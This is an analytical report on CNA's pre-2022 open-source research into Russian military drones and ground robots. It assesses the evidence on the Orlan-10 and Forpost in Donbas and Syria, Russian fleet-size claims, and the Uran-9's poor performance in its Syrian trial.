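# CNA's research on Russian drones and ground robots before 2022

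## What did CNA study, and how did it know?

In the decade before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russia rebuilt its military drone fleet and developed ground robots to clear mines, scout and fight. Its armed forces had fewer than 200 drones in 2012 and 2013 and more than 2,000 by mid-2020, according to Samuel Bendett, an American analyst of Russian military technology at CNA, a research organisation that serves mainly the US Navy. He gave those figures in a talk at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, which CNAS published as *Transcript from Russian Advances in Military Automation and AI* (2020). He and his CNA colleagues followed the Russian effort through what Russians published about it.

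In this report, a drone is an unmanned aerial vehicle (UAV), and a ground robot is an unmanned ground vehicle (UGV) that drives on wheels or tracks. A claimed capability is one that a manufacturer, an official or a state news outlet says a machine has. A demonstrated capability is one that the machine has shown in a trial or in combat, according to evidence independent of its promoters. CNA's analysts had plenty of information about claimed capabilities but much less about demonstrated ones.

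### CNA and its Russia programme

CNA is a nonprofit organisation in Arlington, Virginia. It runs the Center for Naval Analyses, a federally funded research and development centre, meaning a research body dedicated to the work of a particular government sponsor. The Center is the only one the Department of the Navy has, though it also works for other defence agencies.

The *Russia Studies Program* page traces CNA's work on Russia back to studies of Soviet naval doctrine in the 1960s. The programme employs native Russian speakers and writes both classified and unclassified studies. Outsiders can read only the unclassified ones, so CNA may have known more than it published.

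Bendett came to the subject from the National Defense University, where he worked on emerging technologies for government response to crises, according to *Samuel Bendett*, his biography at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank. By 2017 he was an associate research analyst in CNA's Russia programme, and he later became an adviser to it. *Russia Aims to Close the Technology Gap With the United States* (Mind Matters, 2020) describes him as fluent in Russian and as an adviser to CNA's Center for Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence. He also held posts at the American Foreign Policy Council and later at CNAS, and he published much of his best-known writing under those affiliations or in magazines.

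### The publications, and whose opinion they are

The public record on robots starts in 2017. Bendett spoke at CSIS that October, and Breaking Defense reported the talk in *Russian Robots*. In December he published *Red Robots Rising* (2017), a survey of the whole field, in the online journal The Strategy Bridge. It covers systems ranging from hand-launched drones to a nuclear-armed underwater vehicle. A blog post on Russian ground robots followed in June 2018, for the US Army's Mad Scientist Laboratory.

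CNA's own series began later, in 2020, when its Russia programme started a newsletter every two weeks on artificial intelligence (AI) in Russia. Issue 5 of CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2020) came out on 1 July 2020, and issue 20 (2021) on 16 February 2021. In May 2021 came a report of more than 200 pages that drew on the newsletters, *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia*, by Edmonds, Bendett and colleagues (2021). The team wrote it for the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), then the Pentagon's central office for AI. The last publication was *Russian Military Autonomy in a Ukraine Conflict*, a short paper by Edmonds and Bendett (2022) on how Russia might use unmanned systems against Ukraine. CNA (2022) gives its publication date as 2 February 2022, about three weeks before the invasion.

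These texts carry different levels of authority. CNA issued the 2021 report as "the best opinion of CNA at the time of issue". It issued the newsletters and the 2022 paper as "occasional papers", which give the authors' opinions and not necessarily CNA's, even though the JAIC sponsored them too. Bendett's articles and talks elsewhere give his personal views. He made the distinction explicit in his April 2021 slides, *Russian Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research, Development, Test & Evaluation (RDT&E)* (2021), which describe CNA's work for the Navy and then add that no defence agency had funded the webinar.

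In practice, CNA's official work and Bendett's outside writing overlapped. CNA's project page for *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* lists his pieces for Defense One and the Modern War Institute alongside the official report. Edmonds and colleagues cite his 2018 blog post in a footnote when they describe Syria as a test bed for ground robots. So when a CNA report and a Bendett article agree, they are usually repeating one analyst's reading of the same Russian material, and their agreement should not count as confirmation.

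### The Russian institutions under observation

Much of this work is about organisations. Bendett said in 2017 that, until a few years earlier, Russia had no coordinated policy for taking military robots from concept to purchase, and firms designed whatever they liked. In 2014 the Ministry of Defence (MOD) approved a programme called "Creation of Prospective Military Robotics through 2025" and formed a robotics commission under the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu. The programme is classified, but Bendett said in his CNAS talk that it covers aircraft, ground vehicles, and vessels on and under the water. He suspected that the MOD had revised it after Syria. The MOD claimed publicly, as Breaking Defense noted, that about 30 per cent of Russian military equipment would be unmanned by 2025.

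The Advanced Research Foundation, which Bendett called the "Foundation for Advanced Studies" in 2017, is Russia's rough equivalent of DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. It used an armed ground robot called Nerekhta to test AI and cooperation with drones, and later built another test vehicle, Marker. Breaking Defense dates the foundation to 2014, but CNA, citing the foundation's own website, gives the better-supported date of October 2012. The Russian MOD also has its own robotics research and testing centre, which dates from 2013.

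Manufacturers are also involved, many of them part of Rostec, a state conglomerate of some 800 entities. An MOD directorate known as GUNID coordinates the contractors for military robots. Since 2016 the MOD has held a yearly conference on the "robotization" of the armed forces, where officers, officials and engineers discuss requirements and standards.

Bendett divided this history at 2015, when Russia entered the Syrian war. Before then, industry led, and firms started many projects on their own initiative. Afterwards, the MOD increasingly told industry what it needed. Bendett was not sure the new structure would work, and in *Red Robots Rising* he warned that several offices with overlapping duties might become "their own worst enemy".

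Open sources such as decrees, conference programmes and ministry websites can establish that a commission exists and who chairs it, but not that a robot works.

### Remote control and autonomy

An operator drives a remote-controlled machine and fires its weapons over a radio link or a cable. Autonomy is the machine's ability to carry out some part of its task without those commands. The difference matters in a war with heavy jamming, which can cut off a robot that depends on a radio link.

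Under US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it, while a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a human operator has selected. Edmonds and colleagues found no comparably clear set of terms in Russia. The Russian MOD's military encyclopedia defines a robotic system as one that acts "both autonomously and with an operator in the control loop", and does not separate armed systems from unarmed ones. This definition could cover both a mine-clearing machine that a person controls from a short distance away and a weapon that selects its own targets.

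CNA also sometimes used the word "autonomous" loosely. Its web page for the 2022 paper warned that Russia would bring "a burgeoning set of autonomous capabilities" to a war in Ukraine. The paper's closing table is misleadingly headed "Autonomous systems", although it includes the Uran-6 mine-clearing robot and the Marlin-350, a tethered underwater vehicle. In the body of the paper, Edmonds and Bendett state that Russia's current ground robots are remote controlled, with the operator fairly close by.

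### From Russian announcement to CNA finding

For the 2021 report, the team first collected legal documents, official statements, product information from industry, professional military journals, conference proceedings and individual publications, nearly all in Russian. The chapter on government policy could draw on official documents, while the military chapter relied more on Russian news reports.

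The newsletter, which came next, clearly separated Russian accounts from CNA's own judgement. For example, an item in issue 5 covers an Izvestia article about a plan to let Ka-52M attack helicopters control drones in flight. The item first summarises what Russian military experts told the newspaper about a shared network for intelligence and command, then gives the article's title and a link. Under the label "CNA Commentary", the analysts then add their view that such control systems were still in development and testing, with some tests dating from 2018.

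The newsletter also carried longer "spotlights" on particular systems and organisations, which the team reused in the 2021 report; the description of the Advanced Research Foundation is nearly the same in both. CNA kept a database of Russian unmanned systems. The Russia analysts consulted CNA's autonomy centre on technical questions because, as they admitted, many of the people who discuss AI in their sources may not understand it. The analysts cautioned that they were not offering a technical review.

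In his October 2017 talk, Bendett usefully compared the MOD's ambitions with less flattering facts. The Altius, a long-range drone that Russia had advertised heavily, was so late and over budget that it might be "indefinitely" delayed. News had come that morning that the manufacturer's director had been removed. The Forpost, then the mainstay among larger drones, was an Israeli design, and the Uran-6 was originally Croatian.

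CNA's analysts could question some Russian claims just by reading them carefully. When the news agency TASS reported a "swarm" of drones at the Kavkaz-2020 exercise, Edmonds and colleagues pointed out that the report gave no number of aircraft and did not show whether they had worked collectively to solve a problem, as a swarm does. They were similarly skeptical when the head of the institute that developed the POM-3 landmine said its seismic sensor could tell a soldier from a farmer. They replied that mines triggered by a target's signature are nothing new, and that it was unclear what role AI played and what assumptions about passersby the mine would rely on.

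But there was often nothing to compare a claim with. Shoigu claimed that the supercomputer at Russia's national defence command centre could store 236 petabytes of data, against 12 for the Pentagon's, and CNA attributed the figure to him without further comment. The 2021 report also uses "purportedly" and "reportedly" often. Such attribution is honest, but it does not make a claim more likely to be true. Nor is a ministry statement more likely to be true because a news agency and two newspapers print it, since all three are repeating one source.

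### Any mention was enough

The main weakness is that most of the people supplying the information had a stake in it. Manufacturers wanted orders at home and abroad, the MOD wanted to look modern, and the research bodies had budgets to justify. How much this matters depends on how the analysts handled claims they could not check, and they documented their approach for the 2021 report.

The report contains two long tables of Russian military systems associated with AI or autonomy, ranging from the Okhotnik heavy combat drone to a Kamaz truck with driver assistance and a system for inspecting steel. A system needed only a mention to be included. Edmonds and colleagues explain that they "cast a wide net", and that in many cases the Russian reporting asserted that a system had "AI components" with little or no detail. Some entries have no name because the analysts could not find one.

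The second table also rates each system's development status on a four-step scale: basic research, prototype development and field tests, fielded prototype, and accepted and in production. The definition of every step begins with "a military or industrial entity has announced", so the scale tracks announced progress. Bendett had described the Altius in 2017 as possibly delayed for good, but it appears in 2021 as a fielded prototype "headed into scaled production in 2021", with a link to an article on TopWar, a Russian military news site.

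The rule is defensible for the report's stated purpose, which was to map who in Russia was working on what. A strict standard of proof would have left out early projects and most of the secretive ones, and the analysts told readers that the threshold was low. But the tables are close to useless as an inventory of what the Russian army could do. They are easy to mistake for one because they have the same columns, and the caveats are in the paragraphs above them.

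Public claims can overstate an existing system, while secrecy can keep a more important one out of open sources. Hildebrandt (2021), reviewing *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* for a German journal of strategic studies, noted that the report relies almost entirely on freely available Russian sources, while Russia's leaders do not usually disclose how advanced their military AI is. When Bendett was asked in his CNAS talk whether Russia was developing underwater robots to attack seabed cables, he answered that the goal was hard to discern from open media.

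Russian sources occasionally reported failures. Edmonds and Bendett learned of the Uran-9 combat robot's problems in Syria from a post on BMPD, a Russian defence blog. Such reports of failure deserve more weight than praise from the same sources, which had little to gain by inventing problems.

The method was weakest on eastern Ukraine. Moscow wanted to be able to deny its part in the fighting there, and Edmonds and colleagues found Russian reporting on the drones it used "fairly limited". For that war, Edmonds and Bendett used Ukrainian outlets, including the news agency Ukrinform and the volunteer investigators of InformNapalm. These outlets had their own interest in what they published, but some of their reports were about drones that Ukrainian forces had shot down.

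## What did Russia learn about drones in Donbas and Syria?

Most of the drones that Ukrainian forces shot down in the east of the country were small, unarmed reconnaissance aircraft, like most of the Russian fleet. Russia had used a few obsolete drones in its 2008 war with Georgia, and they performed so poorly that the Ministry of Defense ordered hundreds of new ones. Large deliveries began in 2013 and 2014, just as war broke out in Donbas, the part of eastern Ukraine where Russian-backed forces fought the government. From 2015 Russia also used drones in Syria, where it intervened in support of Bashar al-Assad's government.

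### The Orlan-10, the Forpost and the Leer-3

The most numerous Russian drone was the Orlan-10, which made up about a third of the fleet, according to *Russian UAVs in Syria* by the Russian military analyst Anton Lavrov. (Edmonds and Bendett, who used this study, date it to 2018, but Lavrov wrote that the Syrian campaign had lasted "more than 18 months", which suggests 2017.) The Orlan-10 weighs 18 kg, carries up to 5 kg of cameras or electronic warfare equipment, and can fly for 14 hours. It sends live video from up to 120 km away, or farther if a second Orlan-10 relays the signal.

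The Orlan is also cheap and portable. The crew launches it from a folding catapult, and it lands by parachute. Once dismantled, it fits into one car with its operators. Two drones with a ground station and a vehicle cost the MOD 35 million roubles, then about $600,000. A Russian brigade's drone company typically has up to 18 Orlans, according to the US Army's Training and Doctrine Command (TRADOC, 2024), and one command vehicle can control four in flight.

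The Forpost is a licensed copy of the Israeli Searcher II. It weighs 450 kg and needs a runway. Its much better optics let it watch a target from too far away for anyone on the ground to notice it. In a 2021 chapter for the London institute Chatham House, Bendett gives its range as 250 km. When Lavrov wrote, Russia had only ten sets of three aircraft, six of which the navy operated.

The Leer-3 is an electronic warfare system made up of several Orlan-10 drones and a ground station. The drones carry equipment that jams mobile phones and interferes with cell towers. In *Russia's UAVs and UCAVs*, a study for the Jamestown Foundation, McDermott (2022) writes that the system can also send its own messages to the phones it has cut off. Russian forces used it in both Donbas and Syria.

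### Why drones mattered in Donbas

Moscow denied that its troops were fighting in Donbas and kept its air force out of the war. Edmonds and Bendett argue that this made drones particularly important there, because manned aircraft were not available to share the reconnaissance and targeting. Their reasoning is sound, because using drones avoided the risk that Ukraine would capture a Russian pilot after a crash.

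Wreckage from Donbas is some of the best evidence on Russian drones from before 2022. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons, examined drones of six models that Ukrainian forces recovered in the Donetsk region. McDermott reproduces its findings. Ukrainian forces brought down a Forpost near Pisky in May 2015, and its meter recorded 723 flight hours. Date marks showed that some of the drone's parts had come from Israel in mid-2013. The six models contained components from companies in ten countries outside Russia, including the United States and Germany.

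The wrecks prove that Russian military drones flew over Donbas, and the meter shows that at least one had been heavily used. They do not show what the drones found or whether anyone hit it. A much-cited example of a strike linked to drones is the 2014 attack on Ukrainian units massed at the village of Zelenopillya. In *Reconnaissance Fires Complex Part 1*, the commentator Duncan McCulloch attributes the destruction to drone-directed artillery and writes that it terrified many in Western defence circles.

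Ukrainian soldiers also gave some evidence that the Orlan-10 had improved. Edmonds and Bendett report that by January 2022 the soldiers were seeing Orlan-10s at 6 km, above the 5 km ceiling that Lavrov gives, and finding the upgraded ones harder to jam. The soldiers may have misjudged the altitude, but they had no reason to make a Russian drone sound better than it was.

### From detection to corrected fire

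A drone helps artillery only if the gunners can act on its pictures before the target moves. Soviet gunners had relied on pilots who circled within reach of enemy air defences, or on fast drones whose film the crew had to recover before anyone could use it. Grau and Bartles (2016) explain in *Integration of unmanned aerial systems within Russian artillery* that modern drones let Russian artillery locate targets in real time, correct its fire and assess the damage.

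What Russia calls a reconnaissance-fire complex links sensors, a command post and guns at the tactical level. The larger reconnaissance-strike complex does the same with aircraft and long-range missiles. In *The Russian Reconnaissance Fire Complex Comes of Age*, Grau and Bartles trace both to Soviet work on hitting valuable targets in near-real time.

An unsigned and undated guide, *For Massed Fires by Russian Forces*, sets out the sequence as Russian forces practised it in Ukraine:

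1. A drone at higher altitude finds a target.
2. A second drone, flying lower, fixes its coordinates.
3. A command system combines the reports and sends an order to the guns.
4. The guns fire, and a drone observes where the shells land.
5. The crew corrects the aim, and the guns fire again.

The guide puts the total time at as little as 10 to 15 minutes, which is fast enough to catch a parked column or a battery that stays in place after firing. McCulloch recounts that a senior Russian general boasted in 2017 of a far shorter time, 10 seconds between detection and engagement.

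It is less clear how widely Russian units could do this. Lavrov wrote that Orlan-10s and Forposts could be connected to automated fire-control systems, and in November 2021 the head of Russia's missile and artillery troops told Izvestia that all artillery formations had drones and could strike in close to real time. But McDermott also quotes a 2017 conference paper whose co-author, V. A. Agamalyan, ran a Russian drone company. It lists faults in the MOD's small drones. Equipment from different makers did not work together, jamming threatened the control links, and the drones were not included in the automated command systems then under development. Units also planned each drone's flights separately, so commanders could not concentrate drones where they needed them.

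Agamalyan may have hoped to sell a remedy, but he was criticising his own industry in front of its main customer, which makes him more believable than a general describing his own branch. Some of the faults may have disappeared by 2021, but an interview with the general in charge is weak evidence of that.

### What the Syrian flight figures can bear

Russia acknowledged its drones in Syria and published statistics about them. Edmonds and Bendett cite three sets of figures from Russian officials. Shoigu said in October 2017 that drones had flown 16,000 missions and 96,000 hours. By July 2018 the MOD's totals were over 23,000 missions and 140,000 hours. In late 2017 Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff, said that Russian forces operated 60 to 70 drones daily.

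The two totals allow a rough check. The intervention officially began on 30 September 2015, and the two announcements came 252 days apart, on 27 October 2017 and 6 July 2018.

| Period | Missions | Hours | Hours per mission | Missions per day | Average number in the air |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2015 to October 2017 | 16,000 | 96,000 | 6.0 | 21 | 5 |
| October 2017 to July 2018 | 7,000 | 44,000 | 6.3 | 28 | 7 |

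The average mission lasted six hours, which is well within the Orlan-10's 14-hour endurance but high for a fleet with many short-range drones, so the Orlan-10 and the Forpost must have done most of the flying. Lavrov reached the same conclusion from photographs, videos and reports of losses, and found hardly any reports of the lightest models in Syria.

The daily figure is harder to reconcile with the totals. If 60 to 70 drones had each flown once a day, they would have made between 15,000 and 17,600 flights in those 252 days, more than twice the reported 7,000. Other counts are also lower. *Syrian Experience Urges Russia to Introduce UCAVs* (2018), from the aviation news service AIN, reports that flights rose from 400 a month to 1,000, or about 33 a day. Lavrov's *The Russian Air Campaign in Syria* (2018), which CNA published, gives 300 a week at the height of the fighting in 2017, or about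 43 a day. AIN also dates the 16,000 total to December 2017 rather than October, which would raise the later rate to about 34 a day.

McDermott quotes the Israeli scholar Dmitry Adamsky as writing that 60 to 70 drones were over Syria "at any given moment". This version of the figure is impossible, because that many drones constantly in the air would have flown 96,000 hours in about two months.

The number is plausible as a count of the drones Russia had in Syria at one time. Lavrov counted 70 there in spring 2016, and the MOD reported about 80 in 2017, according to AIN's *Extent of Russian UAV Use Over Syria Revealed* (2017). At 28 missions a day, each drone would have flown roughly every second or third day, which is believable for light aircraft that land by parachute.

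Physical evidence also supports heavy use. Sixteen thousand flights by 70 or 80 drones would average at least 200 each, although Russia presumably replaced some of the drones along the way. The Orlan-10 has a nominal life of 100 flights, but Lavrov reports that some of those lost in Syria had flown far more and had obvious field repairs. The totals are therefore plausible, though nobody outside the MOD has audited them.

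Two related claims are less plausible. Shoigu said that drones were watching almost the whole of Syria around the clock, but with an average of five to seven in the air, they could hardly have watched more than selected places continuously. Edmonds and Bendett also repeat the claim that drones flew more often than manned aircraft. Yet Lavrov's paper for CNA counts more than 34,000 combat sorties by Russian jets and bombers by December 2017, well above the July 2018 total of 23,000 drone missions. The claim may hold for 2018 alone, when fighting had eased. Lavrov (2020), in *Russian Aerial Operations*, gives a total for jets of about 45,000 after four years, or some 17 a day from the end of 2017.

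The MOD published total flight hours for its drones but no comparable figures on their results. It did not break the totals down by model, or report how many targets the drones found and how many of those were real. Its claims about air strikes are a poor guide to results, because it counted a target as "destroyed" after any close explosion. In November 2015 it released video of a strike on what it called a militants' "tent camp". Lavrov writes that the site was a granary with sacks under sailcloth. A year later an Islamic State force retook Palmyra despite the Russian air group, and Lavrov judged that the group's reconnaissance was still weak.

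The opposition was also weak in the air. Russia had lost at least ten drones by the time of Lavrov's first study, but most showed no combat damage and had probably broken down. Russian crews learned in Syria to sustain drone operations for years, but they got little practice against an army that could jam their drones or shoot them down in large numbers.

### Finding targets without being able to hit them

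Drones made Russian air strikes more effective. In the cycle Lavrov describes, a drone or a controller on the ground sent the target's coordinates to an aircraft already on patrol. The aircraft's computer calculated the approach and released one bomb. A drone or the controller then checked the result, and if the bomb had missed, the aircraft made another pass five to ten minutes later. Some targets took four passes. Russian pilots had never worked so closely with drones before.

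A truck, unlike a building, might be gone after ten minutes. Lavrov calls the inability to hit moving targets the air force's biggest problem. He mainly blames a lack of suitable munitions, but also shoulder-fired missiles that kept aircraft high. He expected armed drones to take over strikes on moving targets. Bendett makes a similar point in his Chatham House chapter and adds that each strike by a manned aircraft put a pilot at risk.

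Russia had almost no armed drones to send to Syria. In his first study, Lavrov called this the campaign's "one critical flaw", when the Americans, Israelis, Iranians and Turks all had them in the region. The MOD had ordered the development of medium and heavy drones in 2011, but the programmes ran late. It tested the Orion, which weighs about a tonne, in Syria in 2019 and took it into service in late 2020 as its first official combat drone. The Jerusalem Post's *Video shows Russian armed drones were used in Syria in recent years* describes footage of an armed Orion.

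According to McDermott, Rostec announced in February 2021 that it had tested two loitering munitions, the KUB and the Lancet, in Syria, and in April the MOD released video of special forces using the Lancet against fixed and moving targets. The video is evidence that the Lancet worked on some occasions, but the MOD chose the clips, so they can't show how often it missed.

In September 2021, Russian forces used armed versions of the Orlan-10 and the Forpost at Zapad-2021, a large exercise with Belarus. Edmonds and Bendett concluded that, with hundreds of Orlans and dozens of Forposts in service, the MOD was gaining a "significant ground attack capability". This is an overstatement, because the exercise did not show that the hundreds of Orlans already in service could carry bombs, and the Orlan-10's 5 kg payload allows only a very small bomb. Lavrov had looked at experiments with weapon containers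 on the Orlan-10 and thought it poorly suited to the role. The Forpost was more promising, but Russia had few of them.

### The militants' quadcopters

Militants fighting Russia in Syria flew small commercial quadcopters, which were hard to detect and cost far less than the missiles Russia fired at them. They also built longer-range drones that carried bombs. In January 2018, 13 home-made drones attacked the Russian airbase at Khmeimim and the naval base at Tartus. Jamming and short-range missiles stopped the raid, but more raids followed. The MOD later claimed to have shot down over a hundred small drones in two years. According to *Russian Lessons Learned in Syria* (Thomas, 2020), Gerasimov counted layered defences against such drones among the campaign's achievements.

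Edmonds and Bendett drew a second lesson, that any armed force could now buy a small air arm. They connected it to the MOD's 2019 announcement that it would start acquiring quadcopters, and to its confirmation in January 2021 of mass purchases for all the services. The quadcopters were mainly for reconnaissance, though the analysts noted that such drones could also drop small munitions. Ukraine already suspected Russia of secretly attacking its ammunition depots this way, which Russia denied.

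The lesson was correct, and the MOD evidently understood it. But Edmonds and Bendett give no figures for quadcopters bought or delivered, so they show only that the MOD intended to buy them.

### More than 2,000 drones

The size of the whole fleet is also a Russian claim, although Edmonds and Bendett write of the "2000+ drone fleet" without attributing the number. Shoigu spoke of about 500 drones in February 2014. Lavrov gives 1,720 for late 2015 and 260 more in 2016, which makes 1,980. According to a Russian military newspaper cited in the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia's Armed Forces Exploit Robotic Technology to Transform Operational Capability*, the fleet then grew by ten per cent in 2017, to around 2,200.

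McDermott puts Russia's drone fleet at around 1,800 in 2018, but in December of that year Shoigu claimed more than 2,100 and promised 300 new ones annually, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Syrian Experience Provides New Impetus for Russia’s UAV Strategy (Part One)*. Three years at that rate should have brought the total to about 3,000, yet in November 2021 Vladimir Putin said only that it exceeded 2,000. Deliveries may have fallen short, losses and retirements may have offset them, or officials may have just kept repeating "over 2,000".

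Even an accurate total would be a poor measure of fighting power, because it would count a hand-launched drone with a range of 15 km the same as a Forpost. When Lavrov wrote, every Russian drone except the Forposts weighed 30 kg or less.

### Did Nagorno-Karabakh change anything?

In the autumn of 2020, Azerbaijan defeated Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh with the help of Turkish combat drones and Israeli loitering munitions. Edmonds and Bendett write that the Russian military drew several lessons, above all that Russia too would benefit from such weapons. McDermott disagrees, having found no evidence that the war influenced or sped up Russia's existing programmes for armed drones. He argues that it only confirmed what the General Staff already thought.

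McDermott's account of the direction of policy fits the dates better. The MOD had commissioned larger drones nine years before the war. The heavy Okhotnik first flew in August 2019, the Orion went to Syria the same year, and the Lancet's maker announced in July 2019 that testing was complete. Edmonds and Bendett also offer weak support for their main lesson. They cite a newspaper article by Ruslan Pukhov, a civilian defence analyst in Moscow, which is better evidence of debate in Russia than of a military decision.

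Bendett writes in his Chatham House chapter that after the war the MOD asked industry to speed up work on combat drones and loitering munitions. Rostec's announcement about the KUB and the Lancet came three months after the ceasefire. The request may well have been real, but neither side shows that it brought any weapon into service sooner.

McDermott did find a clear effect on Russian thinking about defence. Russian specialists calculated that defenders in Syria lost one air-defence system for every five drones destroyed between 2017 and 2019, while defenders in Karabakh lost 2.25 systems for each drone. In November 2021, three researchers at the army's Combined-Arms Academy used that work to argue for new ground tactics, with jam-resistant air defence for front-line troops and small drones that would ambush other drones.

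## What could the Uran-9 and Nerekhta ground robots do?

Russia's armed ground robots were less mature than its drones. The best known was the Uran-9, a ten-ton tracked vehicle about the size of a small tank, which the company 766 UPTK presented at a Russian arms show in September 2016. Nerekhta was a smaller machine from the Degtyaryov arms plant and the Advanced Research Foundation. Russian officials made big promises about both robots, but detailed trial results became public only for the Uran-9, which performed poorly.

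### The promises

The Uran-9 carried a 30 mm automatic cannon, a 7.62 mm machine gun, four anti-tank missiles and six launchers for thermobaric rockets, which kill by heat and blast. Hollings lists these weapons and a claimed control range of 3 km in *Russia claims its unmanned drone-tank has seen combat in Syria*. Bendett (2018) writes in *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots* that the robots were supposed to work in teams of three or four, which could extend the range to 6 km. Lifeboat Foundation's *Russia deploys its Uran-9 combat robots in Syria* (2019) adds the claim that the robot could follow a predefined route fully autonomously.

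*Russian Robotics* (Thomas, 2021) uses Russian military journals to describe Nerekhta's three versions. One carried a machine gun for fire support, another did reconnaissance, including for artillery, and the third carried supplies.

In December 2017 Bendett quoted a Russian statement that Nerekhta and other robots had done well at the Alabino testing ground, where they surpassed manned combat vehicles "in a number of parameters". MOD officials said the army would start buying Nerekhta. Bendett did not name the speaker, the parameters or the manned vehicles, so the comparison is almost meaningless. A small robot could easily surpass an armoured vehicle by being smaller or lighter and still be far worse in combat.

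A month later, Bendett (2018) repeated the purchase plan in *Russia Is Poised To Surprise The US In Battlefield Robotics*. He argued that Russia trailed the West in microelectronics and communications but might be "inching ahead" in designing, testing and working out how to use unmanned systems. The US Army wanted ground robots mainly to scout and to support soldiers, while Russia was considering robots that would fight beside or ahead of its troops. He suggested that American planners might want larger fighting robots of their own.

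The article is more cautious than its headline. It describes the Uran-9, Nerekhta and similar machines as technology testbeds and says the Russians were hardly "ten feet tall" in this field. Bendett also wrote that Russia was putting its armed robots through "rigorous trials", but he cited no results from them.

In mid-March, Shoigu raised expectations further by announcing that serial production of combat robots "may start already this year" (Bendett, 2018, *What Moscow Thinks About When It Thinks About War Robots*).

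### Did the Uran-9 fight in Syria?

The Russian state outlet Sputnik and several blogs had already published a dubious story about Russian robots in Syria. They said Syrian government troops had attacked in Latakia province with six Platform-M and four Argo robots and killed about 70 rebels without any deaths of their own. Bellingcat's *Were Russian Combat Robots Used in Syria?* (2016) examined the story's origins. Bendett later wrote that an international investigation had found the battle probably did not happen as described.

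In spring 2018 Yuri Borisov, then a deputy defence minister, told the news agency RIA Novosti that the Uran-9 had proved itself in Syria. He offered no pictures. A blurry image circulated, but most observers thought it showed a modified Syrian army T-55 tank. Bendett told Hollings that Russian media should have covered such a test heavily because Russians were so proud of the machine, though the military might have kept the test secret.

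Borisov was right that the Uran-9 had been in Syria. The Lifeboat Foundation reports that photos and footage of one there appeared online in late 2019, and it cites official sources for a deployment in 2018. Army Recognition's *Strong failures of Russian Uran-9 unmanned ground vehicle in Syria* (2018) dates the deployment to May 2017. At least part of the trial took place before April 2018, because a military researcher presented results that month.

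It is much less clear whether the Uran-9 fought anyone. The blog btvtinfo (2019) published an English version of the researcher's list of faults, which refers to "combat use" and "combat missions". Edmonds and Bendett use the weaker phrase "near-combat conditions". None of these accounts identifies a battle, an opponent or a target that the robot hit, and none attributes a fault to enemy fire or jamming. The safest reading is that Russia tested the Uran-9 in a war zone, possibly with some shooting at real targets.

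### Anisimov's paper

The researcher was A. P. Anisimov of the MOD's 3rd Central Research Institute. He spoke at a defence and security conference held at the Kuznetsov Naval Academy in St Petersburg from 3 to 6 April 2018. Bendett analysed his findings that June, and btvtinfo's version adds details such as the missile faults.

| Part of the robot | Anisimov's findings in Syria |
|---|---|
| Control link | Reliable to 300–500 m on average among low buildings; 17 losses of control of up to a minute and two of up to an hour and a half |
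| Running gear | Unreliable rollers and suspension springs |
| 30 mm cannon | Six delays and one failure; could fire only when the robot stood still |
| Anti-tank missiles | Eight faults in the launch circuits |
| Sights | Could identify targets at no more than 2 km; the thermal channel failed twice; operators saw a low-resolution, monochrome picture |
| OCH-4 optical station | Could not detect enemy sights and observation devices; produced a lot of interference |

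The Uran-9's control range was 300 to 500 m, which is 83 to 90 per cent shorter than the advertised 3 km. This comparison is a little unfair, because radio carries much farther over open ground than between houses, and the 3 km figure came without stated conditions. But the makers had designed the Uran-9 for towns, among other places. The National Interest's *This Is the Robot Tank Russia Used in Syria* points out that the control vehicle is likely to come under fire at such short range, and keeping the crew out of danger was the main reason to build the robot.

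The losses of control are harder to interpret. Keller (2018), in *Russia's Much-Hyped Robot Tank Is Actually Steaming Hot Garbage*, noted that it was unclear what "loss of control" meant, though he took it to mean that the robot stopped. The 17 short interruptions add up to 17 minutes at most, while the two long ones could have lasted three hours in total. No one published the number of missions or hours, so it is impossible to calculate how often the link failed. Bendett concluded that the interruptions made the robot "practically useless on the battlefield". That is fair for the long interruptions, since an immobile robot is an easy target, but the robot would often survive a short one.

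The cannon's biggest limitation came from the Uran-9's design, which lacked the stabiliser that keeps a tank's gun and sights on the target as the hull pitches and rolls. The robot therefore had to stop before it could aim the cannon. An official test video hinted at this before the trial results came out. Bendett noted that in the video the robot fired its machine guns on the move but its cannon only at a standstill. The makers had also filmed it in a large field with few obstacles, which would have hidden the problem with the radio link.

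Anisimov had no obvious reason to invent faults, since he worked for the ministry that was promoting the robot. His institute might have gained from a call for more research, but that would hardly explain such a specific list of broken parts. Still, this is a single author's paper about one trial, and Bendett added the words "if true".

### How 300 metres became 33

Western coverage made the evidence look broader than it was and got some of the numbers wrong. The blog BMPD posted about Anisimov's paper on 16 June 2018, and Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia's unmanned mini-tank* reported the findings in English. Defence Blog, Bendett, Keller and btvtinfo all give 300 to 500 m among low-rise buildings, so this is almost certainly what Anisimov wrote.

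Business Insider's *Russia's Uran-9 robot tank reportedly performed horribly in Syria* (2018), which relied on Defence Blog at second hand, correctly converted the range to 984 to 1,640 feet but changed the low buildings to high-rises. Army Recognition then published an article that closely follows Business Insider's wording, including the high-rises, but gives the range as "33 to 54 meters". That error probably came from converting the feet to yards (328 and 547) and losing a digit. The National Interest gives 300 to 400 m, which looks like a simple mistake.

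Overt Defense's *Russia's Killer UGV "Not Able to Perform the Assigned Tasks"* (2019) describes an internal report by the British arms company BAE Systems. The report, which a Spanish analyst had released on Twitter, lists the same lack of stabilisation and firing delays, and its conclusion and forecast of 10 to 15 years match Anisimov's almost word for word. BAE's analyst had probably read Anisimov or the coverage of him, so the report should not count as independent confirmation.

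### A forecast of 10 to 15 years

Anisimov expected that unmanned military systems in general would be unable to take part effectively in combat for the next 10 to 15 years, or until sometime between 2028 and 2033. He must have meant ground robots, since Russia's drones were already useful in Syria. Defence Blog's version of his conclusion is also limited to "conventional combat operations".

His reasons, as Bendett summarises them, went beyond the Uran-9's broken parts. Ground robots everywhere had little autonomy, short communication ranges and trouble telling friend from foe. An operator watching a battle through cameras may not understand what is happening quickly enough to respond. These problems reinforce each other because a robot that cannot act alone needs a constant radio link, and the link is weakest where people would most want to send a robot.

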